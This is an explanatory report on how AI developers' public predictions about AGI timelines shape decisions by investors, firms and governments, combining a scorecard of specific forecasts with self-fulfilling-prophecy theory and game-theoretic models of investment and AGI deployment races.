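# How AI developers' predictions influence businesses and governments that fear being left behind

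## From a prediction to a decision: the basic ideas

In this report, "AI developers" means the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the people who speak for them. They regularly predict in public when AI will match or surpass people and how it will then affect jobs, economic growth and the balance of power between countries. Investors, businesses and governments consider these predictions when they spend money, hire, cut jobs and write laws. They usually have to act years before anyone can tell whether a prediction was right, and many worry about what their rivals will do in the meantime.

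In early 2026, the head of a regional electricity company might have to decide whether to build a power plant to supply a large new data centre. The plant would take years to build and decades to pay off. Around that time, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, told the investor Laurence Fink that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the exchange as a typical example of its kind. If Musk is right, the plant will find customers, but if he is wrong, households may end up paying for a plant that nobody needs. The company could wait until 2031 to see whether he was right, but by then the data-centre operator will have gone to a region where the utility agreed to supply the power.

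Four links connect Musk's remark to the power plant, and to whatever the power plant does to AI:

1. An AI developer publishes a prediction.
2. Other people come to believe it, or expect their rivals to act on it.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made, or make it sooner.
4. Their decisions, added together, change what happens: towards the prediction, away from it, or not at all.

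The "or" in the second link is important, since the head of the utility may think Musk's prediction is nonsense and still build because the utility next door believes it. The chain can also break at any point. People can believe a prediction and do nothing, or spend heavily without making AI arrive any sooner. People who share a belief can also make different decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

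### What the predictions are about

Many of the boldest predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition and note its likeness to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. Others require AI to outperform people at every task, and Musk uses yet another standard, "smarter than any human." Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on AI's effects, AGI could exist in a laboratory for some time without being transformative. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels.

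The choice of level can move a timeline by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question moved answers by another ten to fifteen years. Both dates now seem outdated, since by early 2026 some leaders of the top laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. But the 69-year gap between them is still a good reason to check which event a timeline refers to.

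Sarma and colleagues usefully distinguish three stages: capability (a system can do the work), deployment (organisations use it for the work) and the transformation of society. An intelligence agency may care about capability in a foreign laboratory even if no one deploys it. A power plant that pays off over decades depends on deployment, so the head of a utility can learn fairly little from a predicted date for capability without some view of how fast customers will adopt AI.

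### Forecasts, targets, promises and warnings

Statements about the future also differ in what the speaker is doing. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it turns out to be right or wrong. A target is something the speaker intends to bring about, so the speaker may miss it because of poor execution more than poor foresight. A promise is a commitment to someone, who can complain if the speaker breaks it. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless people act, so it can look mistaken afterwards if people heed it.

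The same statement can mean different things to different audiences. When a chief executive says "We will have AGI by 2030", newspaper readers hear a forecast and the company's staff hear a target. An investor about to invest in the company may hear a promise, and a government without an AI programme may hear a warning.

The word "promise" is also ambiguous. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) describes a Twitter argument about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Jack Stilgoe, using the language of science and technology studies, referred to the researcher David Keith's "promise" that geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy. Keith was not sure what promise he meant. Nerlich thinks Stilgoe meant potential, as in "a promising start", while the others understood a commitment. Keith's book also discussed the dangers immediately after the quoted passage,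 so anyone who read only that passage would miss them.

Developers' essays leave similar room for misunderstanding. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, both published in autumn 2024. In Barkett's reading, each author denies having a prophet's authority but then writes as if he has it. Barkett studied only the essays, so the comparison doesn't show how readers responded to them.

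### Predictions that change their own outcome

The idea that a prediction can alter what it predicts is much older than AI. Merton (1948) gave it its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound and can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash. Then a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue and join it. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so within days the bank fails and the rumour becomes true. Predictions about nature do not have this effect. For example, astronomers' predictions about the return of Halley's comet do not change its orbit.

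Merton was building on a remark by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 paper on AI risk, applies the same idea to AI. It criticizes many scenarios of the AI future for leaving out how people interpret the technology, since their response depends on that interpretation.

Another of Merton's examples is closer to the AI case than the bank is. Two countries become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war without anyone having to panic. In a footnote, Merton also names the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. This is now more often called a self-defeating prediction. A forecast of mass unemployment would be one if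 it frightened a government into preventing the unemployment.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, which makes it hard to apply to AI, because a prediction of AGI by 2030 might come true whether or not anyone believed it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) offers a better test, which is whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. If AGI arrives in 2030 but would otherwise have taken until 2036, the prediction helped to make itself true by attracting money and effort. If AGI would have arrived in 2030 anyway, the prediction was just accurate. An observer in 2030 would see the same thing in both cases. The effect can also be partial, and the feedback coefficient is a single number that gives its direction and size.

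Biggs adds a condition that suits AI less well. The people involved must misread what is happening, as depositors do when they take the bank's collapse as proof that the rumour was right. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs does not call this self-fulfilling because the drivers understand why it happens. Many AI investors also know that their money speeds up AI, so for AI it makes more sense to drop the condition and call a prediction self-fulfilling whenever it comes true because people acted on it.

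It is less clear how often predictions fulfil themselves, and the bank run is a weaker example than its fame suggests. In the research that Biggs reviews, runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. An experiment with music downloads had a similar result. Researchers showed users how popular each song was, then reversed the ranking partway through. Downloads followed the false ranking, but the very best songs gradually climbed back.

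So false beliefs changed behaviour considerably, but the underlying facts still mattered. For AI, those facts are partly technical. Money spent because of a prediction can buy chips and electricity, but it can produce AGI only if more chips and electricity, and the research they make possible, are enough to build it.

### How expectations become obligations

Unlike a bank run, which takes days, a new technology develops over years, and in that time an expectation can become an obligation between people. The central claim of Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is that people convert promises into requirements. A small field called the sociology of expectations grew up around this idea. According to Barkett, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) examines how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent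 and legitimacy that make those promises more likely to come true.

*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle that turns a promise into a funded project. Somebody offers a vague picture of a possible world. Others work out what the technology would have to do for the picture to come true, and they use the resulting list of functions to justify a budget and a project, a protected space in which work can go on. Then the cycle repeats. Over several rounds the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink, but not always. Sometimes the expectations grow until they collapse, and people no longer coordinate around them until they revive in the same or a different form.

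The head of the utility signs a contract with the data-centre operator, borrows against it and hires engineers. From then on, the lenders want the plant finished, and the project no longer depends on anyone believing Musk. A founding article that Nerlich quotes calls this "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

Governments also bind themselves. In *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*, Kerr, Barry and Kelleher examined 41 documents on AI from Britain, Ireland and the European Union. One of their examples is the Turing Institute, which Britain set up in 2015 as its national institute for data science, with almost £42 million of public money. The institute added AI to its name in 2017 and received another £48 million in 2018. This sequence fits the sociologists' account, but it would fit equally well if the government had simply seen that machine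 learning worked and paid for more of it.

Kerr and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie between "generic" performativity, in which people adopt a new way of talking without changing what they do, and "effective" performativity, in which the new talk makes a difference in practice. A minister who mentions AGI in every speech but leaves the budget unchanged is an example of the generic kind. Some writers assume the effective kind. For example, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) claims that imagined futures stand in for knowledge that decision-makers lack, and that they shape research, investment and policy. This may well be true, but only evidence about particular decisions can show it.

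### How to tell whether a prediction caused a decision

Suppose the utility announces its plant a month after Musk's remark. The timing is weak evidence that the remark led to the decision, because the head of the utility may have had other reasons to build.

The operator may have reasons to build the plant other than Musk's prediction. It may have seen for itself that AI was improving. The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It put the figure at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The operator may also have customers waiting today, or interest rates may be low enough to make the plant worth building in almost any future. Or the board may have approved the plant last year and now want a more exciting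 reason for it. Biggs raises this last doubt about Merton's main application, racial discrimination. White Americans' belief that black Americans were less intelligent may have been an excuse for denying them schooling rather than the cause. In principle, one could test whether a belief causes behavior by changing the belief, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether people behave differently.

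Developers' need for money can also influence their predictions, because bold ones help to raise it. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Sarma and colleagues make the common argument that capital investment is a signal with real predictive value, since it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. This holds only to the extent that the investors judged for themselves. If they invested because developers predicted AGI, their spending is not independent evidence for that prediction.

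Randomised experiments are the best way to separate these explanations. A researcher gives a forecast to some decision-makers, chosen at random, and withholds it from the rest, so that any systematic difference in what they do comes from the forecast. In the classic studies of this type, researchers told teachers that certain pupils had special potential, when in fact the pupils had been picked at random. Biggs reports pooled results showing that, under the most favourable conditions, 63 percent of those pupils later scored above the median of the others on an IQ test.

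It is hard to instill beliefs in an experiment. Placebo painkillers reduced pain by 0.27 standard deviations in clinical trials, where patients knew they might be getting a placebo, and by 0.85 in experiments where researchers told participants the drug was effective. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound. A manager who reads a forecast on a researcher's screen may respond less than one who hears it from a famous chief executive with competitors in the room. But the manager in the experiment may also respond more, because a hypothetical investment costs nothing. Researchers also cannot run this kind of experiment on a national budget.

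For a single large decision, the best substitute is written records such as board minutes, budget papers and contracts. These can link a particular decision-maker to a particular statement, as released papers do for the European Commission president's 2025 remark that AI would soon approach human reasoning. Private documents from before the decision deserve the most weight, because public ones often cite whatever sounds authoritative. Kerr and colleagues found that the Commission's 2018 policy paper on AI cites the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture. This shows whose reports officials had available, but not that the policy would have been different without them.

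Market reactions to dated events are weaker evidence than documents. If a share price jumps within an hour of a statement, slow-moving causes such as cheap capital are unlikely to explain it. But developers often make predictions on the day they release a model or announce a deal, and the price responds to all the news at once. The price also reflects only what traders expect, perhaps only what they expect of other traders, so it is evidence about the second link and not about what any company went on to build.

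Surveys of motives are the weakest evidence. People do not always know why they decided something, and "we are preparing for AGI" sounds better than "everyone else was doing it". Answers that embarrass the speaker are more credible, so the admissions in Galanos's interviews provide some evidence even though the sample is small.

Testing the fourth link requires a comparison with a place or time in which people expected something different. Historians of banking can make a rough comparison of this kind, because in the 1920s some American states insured bank deposits and others did not. By one estimate that Biggs cites, insurance halved the number of suspensions due to runs. Such comparisons are much harder to find for AI, because the same predictions reach investors and governments almost everywhere at about the same time.

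## What AI developers predict, why they say it, and how often they have been right

Before relying on a prediction like Musk's, the head of the utility could check how earlier ones turned out. Some of the dates developers named have passed, and a few of the predictions are specific enough to score.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made many of the specific predictions. In a document dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) advised the White House on its planned AI strategy, and the company's published summary gives a date for "powerful AI". The following week, Amodei made forecasts about computer code to a foreign-policy audience, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) includes his warning about office jobs and a forecast that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made in January 2025. At the World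 Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei gave a new date for his programming forecast (Fortune, 2026).

The other predictions in the table are well-known public statements. Sam Altman made one in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* and another in a post on X. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke to reporters, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI spoke to the *Financial Times*. Musk spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and later to Fink.

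| Date | Speaker and source | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk, to Tangen | AI "smarter than the smartest human": "probably next year, within two years" | Missed |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, in Axios | "Probably in 2025", "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | Roughly right for well-specified tasks, but loosely worded |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open for a few more months; partly met |
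| March 2025 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | In "three to six months", "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Missed for the industry; true later at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei, same event | In twelve months, perhaps, "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | Missed for the industry; nearly true at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Hassabis, to reporters | "over the next five to 10 years", "we'll start to move towards" AGI | Not due; too vague to score |
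| May 2025 | Amodei, as Axios paraphrased him | AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Open until 2030; no material rise in US unemployment by July 2026 |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Came true |
| October 2025 | Altman, on X | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | A target with no agreed test |
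| January 2026 | Amodei at Davos, as Fortune paraphrased him | "six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all" software engineering | Open until January 2027; unlikely for the industry |
| January 2026 | Musk, to Fink | AI may be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" | A few weeks left; not met |
| February 2026 | Suleyman, *Financial Times* | Most white-collar tasks "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" | Open until August 2027 |

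Two of these predictions are easy to check. Musk's earlier prediction was wrong, because no AI was smarter than the smartest human by April 2026. Altman's prediction about novel insights came true. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Most of the other predictions are harder to judge. No outcome could contradict the statement that AI "could" wipe out jobs. Amodei was more precise at the Council, where he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. But a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of even this kind of forecast, because someone who is always 75 percent confident should be wrong a quarter of the time. Half the windows in the table are still open, so the record is too short to judge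 whether developers are good forecasters.

### Right about their own offices

The code forecast has been mocked the most, sometimes unfairly. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* called it a failure because AI wrote only about 25 percent of the code at Google and 30 percent at Microsoft. The Google figure dates from late 2024, before Amodei made the forecast. The Microsoft figure dates from mid-2025, around when the three-to-six-month window opened, and is so far below 90 percent that the forecast almost certainly failed for the industry as a whole.

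Amodei's prediction was much more accurate inside Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code there. A securities filing that October reported more cautiously that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing is better evidence because a company can face legal action over what it tells investors. But it covers a month about a year after Amodei's deadline, so it doesn't show when Anthropic passed 90 percent. Other developers have also shifted towards AI-written code, and by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code.

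Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Amodei told the Council that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" just over 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. That was still far from the "most or all" that Amodei had predicted at Davos for software engineering.

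Developers may be describing what they see around them. Their staff use the newest models first, know how to use them and have managers who encourage their use. A bank or a hospital has older software, stricter rules and fewer people who can check the results. So outsiders should probably read a developer's predicted date as the earliest date for a capability, with wide adoption coming later.

The jobs forecast depends even more on adoption. In July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's forecast could still come true, because its window runs until 2030, but anyone who expected high unemployment at the early end of that window was wrong. Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*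 that by May he was "changing the narrative".

Anthropic's date for powerful AI is harder to judge because its definition has four parts:

- ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use of every digital interface that a human worker has
- work on complex tasks without supervision for hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections

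AI has arguably reached the required level in mathematics, and METR's estimate of up to 27 hours puts the best public models between "hours" and "days". "Most disciplines" is a much harder standard, and nobody has shown that AI meets it. If the predicted period ends in early 2027 with AI far ahead in mathematics and behind in biology, people will disagree about whether the prediction came true.

Some statements are too vague to be judged right or wrong. In a 2024 essay quoted by Barkett, Altman placed humanity at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". The statement includes no measure of prosperity and no date for the leap.

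### Researchers, forecasting platforms and definitions

Developers have generally predicted earlier dates than other forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey cited in the previous section, which covered 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave machines that outperform people at every task a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Such machines would be even more capable than Anthropic's "powerful AI", so the researchers disagreed with Anthropic more about how likely "powerful AI" was by 2027 than about whether it was possible.

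Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for this "full automation of labour" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the survey's two medians by saying that full automation also requires deployment. The survey's wording doesn't support that explanation, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

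The gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it but point to differences in how they asked the questions. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

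Another change in wording had a large effect. A random half of the respondents named the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The head of the utility could reach opposite decisions from these two answers.

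The researchers also did badly on the one famous milestone that AI has since passed, which was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The date by which they gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing this appears to have been even later than 2047, but OpenAI's agents did it in 2026. Developers had good reason to believe they knew something that the field as a whole did not. The survey may also underweight the people closest to the newest systems, because industry workers' share of respondents was only 61 percent of their share of non-respondents.

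People on forecasting platforms reacted faster. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, for when the first general AI would arrive moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in early 2025. The 2031 date was still about four years later than the one Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025.

By November 2026 some outside forecasters' predictions had moved close to the developers'. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, 76 years earlier than the survey's. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety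 researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These forecasts are only partly independent of the developers. Kokotajlo and Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and all three forecasters draw on results the developers publish. But none needs to defend a valuation or sell a model, so their early dates are hard to dismiss as marketing.

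### Why developers make predictions

The most obvious motive is money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* notes that OpenAI raised the largest funding round ever by a private technology start-up while experts still disputed whether AGI was feasible. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises of a transformed civilisation at some undefined future time. Nobody can check these promises now, so they can attract investment for much longer than an exaggerated product claim. Such promises suit venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies that might grow enormously.

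This describes the "next leap in prosperity" well, but not the code forecast, which exposed Amodei to ridicule within six months. However, a short deadline can work like a distant one if the speaker keeps postponing it. In April 2024 Musk gave a deadline of two years, and before it passed he had moved it to the end of 2026.

Barkett accepts that the essays by Altman and Amodei are signals to investors and regulators. Writing as though AGI is inevitable supports a company's valuation, and writing about its benefits for humanity makes strict regulation less likely. But Barkett thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the essays also help to create the authority with which the two men speak. Both men present AGI as the next step in history, admit to risks within a generally optimistic story, and imply that their own companies are essential without advertising them. Barkett thinks these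 similarities are significant because the two are rivals with every reason to sound different.

Barkett's analysis of the essay's style is persuasive, but we can't use it to judge whether the predictions are right, because someone who correctly expected AGI in 2027 might write the same essay.

Predictions also help with recruiting, though the evidence for this is weaker. The best example is Anthropic. Amodei told the Council that he and his future co-founders were among the first at OpenAI to see that AI would keep improving with more computation and data. They expected the trend to continue as the cost of training a model rose from thousands of dollars to billions. They left to start a company because of this forecast and their distrust of OpenAI's leadership. People who share an unusual belief about the future have a good reason to work together, and a salary elsewhere may not draw them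 away.

A third motive is to influence government policy. Anthropic used the date it predicted in its submission to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Some of these measures would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors or give it cheaper electricity, but the testing and security measures would impose costs on it.

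The submission gave the date as "late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei said in person the following week that it could take two, three or "maybe four years", with up to a 30 percent chance that he was wrong. An official who read only the summary would have seen the early end of his range and none of the doubt. The company may have meant to apply pressure, or it may have lost the doubt when condensing a long argument into a few paragraphs. Either way, governments would benefit from asking developers for a range and a probability.

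Developers say they make these predictions to warn people about something they can see coming. Amodei told Axios that "we, as the producers of this technology, have a duty" to be honest about what is coming. He expected critics to reply, "You're just hyping it up", and suggested that they ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?"

That question doesn't rebut the charge of hype, but there is some evidence that the concern is sincere. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed it too, and people have less reason to exaggerate when nobody will quote them. Amodei also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models, which he said was not in his economic interest. More recently, he has called for binding regulation of AI, comparing it to cars, aircraft and drugs.

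These signs of good faith are weaker than they look. A company risks little by proposing a tax that no legislature is about to pass, and a large company may cope with regulation more easily than a small rival. A warning about jobs can also advertise the product. If AI can replace half of entry-level office staff, employers will want to buy it, and Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. McCrory's essay is more convincing because it undercut a prediction that had brought the company great attention, but it appeared two months after Amodei had begun to soften that prediction.

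An executive can have several of these motives at once. One who sincerely expects AGI in two years will also want money, staff and favourable rules, and will use the same prediction to ask for all three. For someone deciding whether to build a power plant, the accuracy of the executive's past predictions is a better guide than guesses about sincerity.

### What happens to a prediction in the press

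Most people hear about these predictions through the news, which can make them sound firmer than they were. Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune (2025) quoted this accurately, but a photo caption in the same article turned it into a flat prediction that AI would be writing all code "this time next year". The article also changed "90 percent of the code" to "90% of all the code produced", which makes the prediction's later failure look worse.

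Whom journalists quote may matter more than how they paraphrase them. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, such as its developers or vendors, 71 percent emphasised benefits over costs. The share was 46 percent among articles that also quoted other people, and 12 percent among those that quoted nobody with a stake.

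This doesn't prove that quoting vendors makes journalists more positive. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the vendor, while one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. Vicsek and colleagues also found that 21 percent of the articles quoting only interested parties still emphasised costs, usually because the journalists added criticism of their own.

The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, when coverage of AI was quieter. Most used the language of neither hype nor disappointment, though disappointment was more common than hype. AGI hardly appeared, and only five articles mentioned mass job losses. Sorting more recent coverage into benefits and costs would count Amodei's warning about jobs as a cost, but miss that it also makes his product sound extraordinarily powerful.

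### When results change minds

Some people ignored the developers' dates and changed their minds only when they saw results. Earlier in 2026, for example, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models were less useful at work because they couldn't learn as people do. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

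The biggest reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the following year they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at, because researchers try many combinations of known ideas, can measure whether a model has improved, and can make progress without a deep new theory.

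The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care much less about theory than mathematicians do. This reply is convincing for AI research, but less so for the claim about experts in every field, since many jobs offer no quick way to check whether an answer is right. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that this was "not what I am seeing at all".

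Patel's change of mind is therefore mostly a response to evidence, but developers supplied much of it. Besides METR's findings, he relies on Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads and on OpenAI's figures for its researchers' use of coding agents. He also says that companies now use mathematical results to "hype up future model releases". A solved problem is much better evidence than a prediction because anyone with the skill can check the proof, but the company still chooses which results to announce and when.

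## Why a doubtful prediction can be enough to act on

The record of developers' predictions is too short to show how much to trust the next one. A firm can still give a prediction a rough probability, and may well conclude that it is probably wrong. Even then, investing can make sense if missing a real change would cost the firm far more than preparing for one that never happens. The cost of missing a real change depends partly on what competitors do.

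### A game with two firms

In a simple example, two competing firms hear a prediction that AI will transform their industry within three years. Each must decide whether to invest now or wait, without knowing the other's choice. Investing costs $30 million. The prediction is true with probability *p*. If it is true, a firm that invested gains $50 million, and a firm that waited while its rival invested loses $100 million because its customers leave. If it is false, a firm that invested loses its $30 million. If both firms wait, neither gains or loses.

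Each firm's expected result, after paying for any investment, is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 50*p* − 30 | 50*p* − 30 |
| Firm waits | 0 | −100*p* |

A firm that expects its rival to wait should invest only if 50*p* − 30 is more than 0, which means *p* above 0.6. A firm that expects its rival to invest has to compare 50*p* − 30 with −100*p*, and investing is better whenever *p* is above 0.2. This gives three zones:

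- Below 0.2, both firms wait, whatever they expect of each other.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 0.6, both firms invest regardless.

Suppose both firms put the probability at 0.4, so both think the prediction is probably wrong. If they both invest, each pays 30 for a 40 percent chance of gaining 50, an expected loss of 10. They would be better off if both waited, which would cost them nothing. But both investing is stable, because a firm that switches to waiting while its rival invests expects to lose 40 instead of 10. Both waiting is also stable, because a firm that invests alone expects to lose 10.

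Which of these two outcomes occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At *p* = 0.4, investing costs a firm 10 on average whatever its rival does, while waiting costs it 40 multiplied by the probability that the rival invests. So a firm should invest if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will.

A public prediction can therefore change firms' decisions without persuading anyone. Suppose each firm has long put *p* at 0.4 and is 90 percent sure that the other will wait. Then a famous chief executive repeats the prediction on television. Neither firm finds it more believable, but each knows that the other's directors and lenders were watching too. If each now sees a 30 percent chance that the other will invest, both invest. A confidential memo with the same forecast would have had less effect, because neither firm would know that the other had read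 it.

The firms have to take the prediction somewhat seriously, since if they give it a probability below 0.2, they wait even when they are certain that the rival will invest. But if the data-centre operator pays for the utility's plant whether or not the prediction comes true, building the plant depends on what the operator believes, and the utility could profit even if its own managers think the prediction is nonsense.

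In this game, the loss of 100 represents the fear of being left behind. Technology executives describe similar outcomes when they say that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting.

### Moving early to stop a rival

Real firms also choose when to invest, which creates another pressure: to preempt rivals. Preemption means acting early, at a higher cost or risk, to stop a rival from acting first. The classic analysis is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) clearly explains their argument.

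Two firms can adopt a technology whose price falls over time, which gives both a good reason to wait. But whoever adopts first has the market to itself for a while, because the other firm would earn less against a competitor and holds back while the price keeps falling. At some point, going first therefore becomes better than going second. If one firm plans to adopt on the ideal date, its rival gains by adopting the day before, which gives the firm a reason to adopt a day earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

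The threat of a rival adopting first can make a firm adopt much sooner. In one of Steg's numerical illustrations, the price falls by about 8 percent per period. A firm that was certain of going first would wait about 15 periods and pay 30 percent of the starting price. When a rival could go first instead, one of them adopts after about 7 periods and pays 56 percent. This competition reduces the value of going first by about a fifth.

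Fudenberg and Tirole found limits to this result. Going first and going second become equally valuable when there are two firms, but not always when there are more. If a firm gains little enough by moving first, both firms adopting late is also stable.

A prediction can therefore lead firms to adopt AI sooner without changing how useful they think it will be, if it convinces them that early adopters will lock in the customers. A prediction that only makes firms more optimistic about AI's usefulness is less likely to hurry them. *Paying for Progress* (2026), which models hospitals deciding when to adopt a technology, finds that optimism about the future is not enough to make a hospital enter early at an initial loss, because it can enter later instead. The hospital also needs some reward for being early, such as locking in patients before its rivals do or learning from experience.

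### Races to build AGI

Several papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI developers, or to countries, in a race where a mistake could harm everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players who can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and whoever deployed it takes the whole prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and both players lose *D*, even if only one of them deployed. The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

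Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player does better by leading than by following once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A greater danger widens the region. If the catastrophe would cost each player 200, it stretches from 20 to 220.

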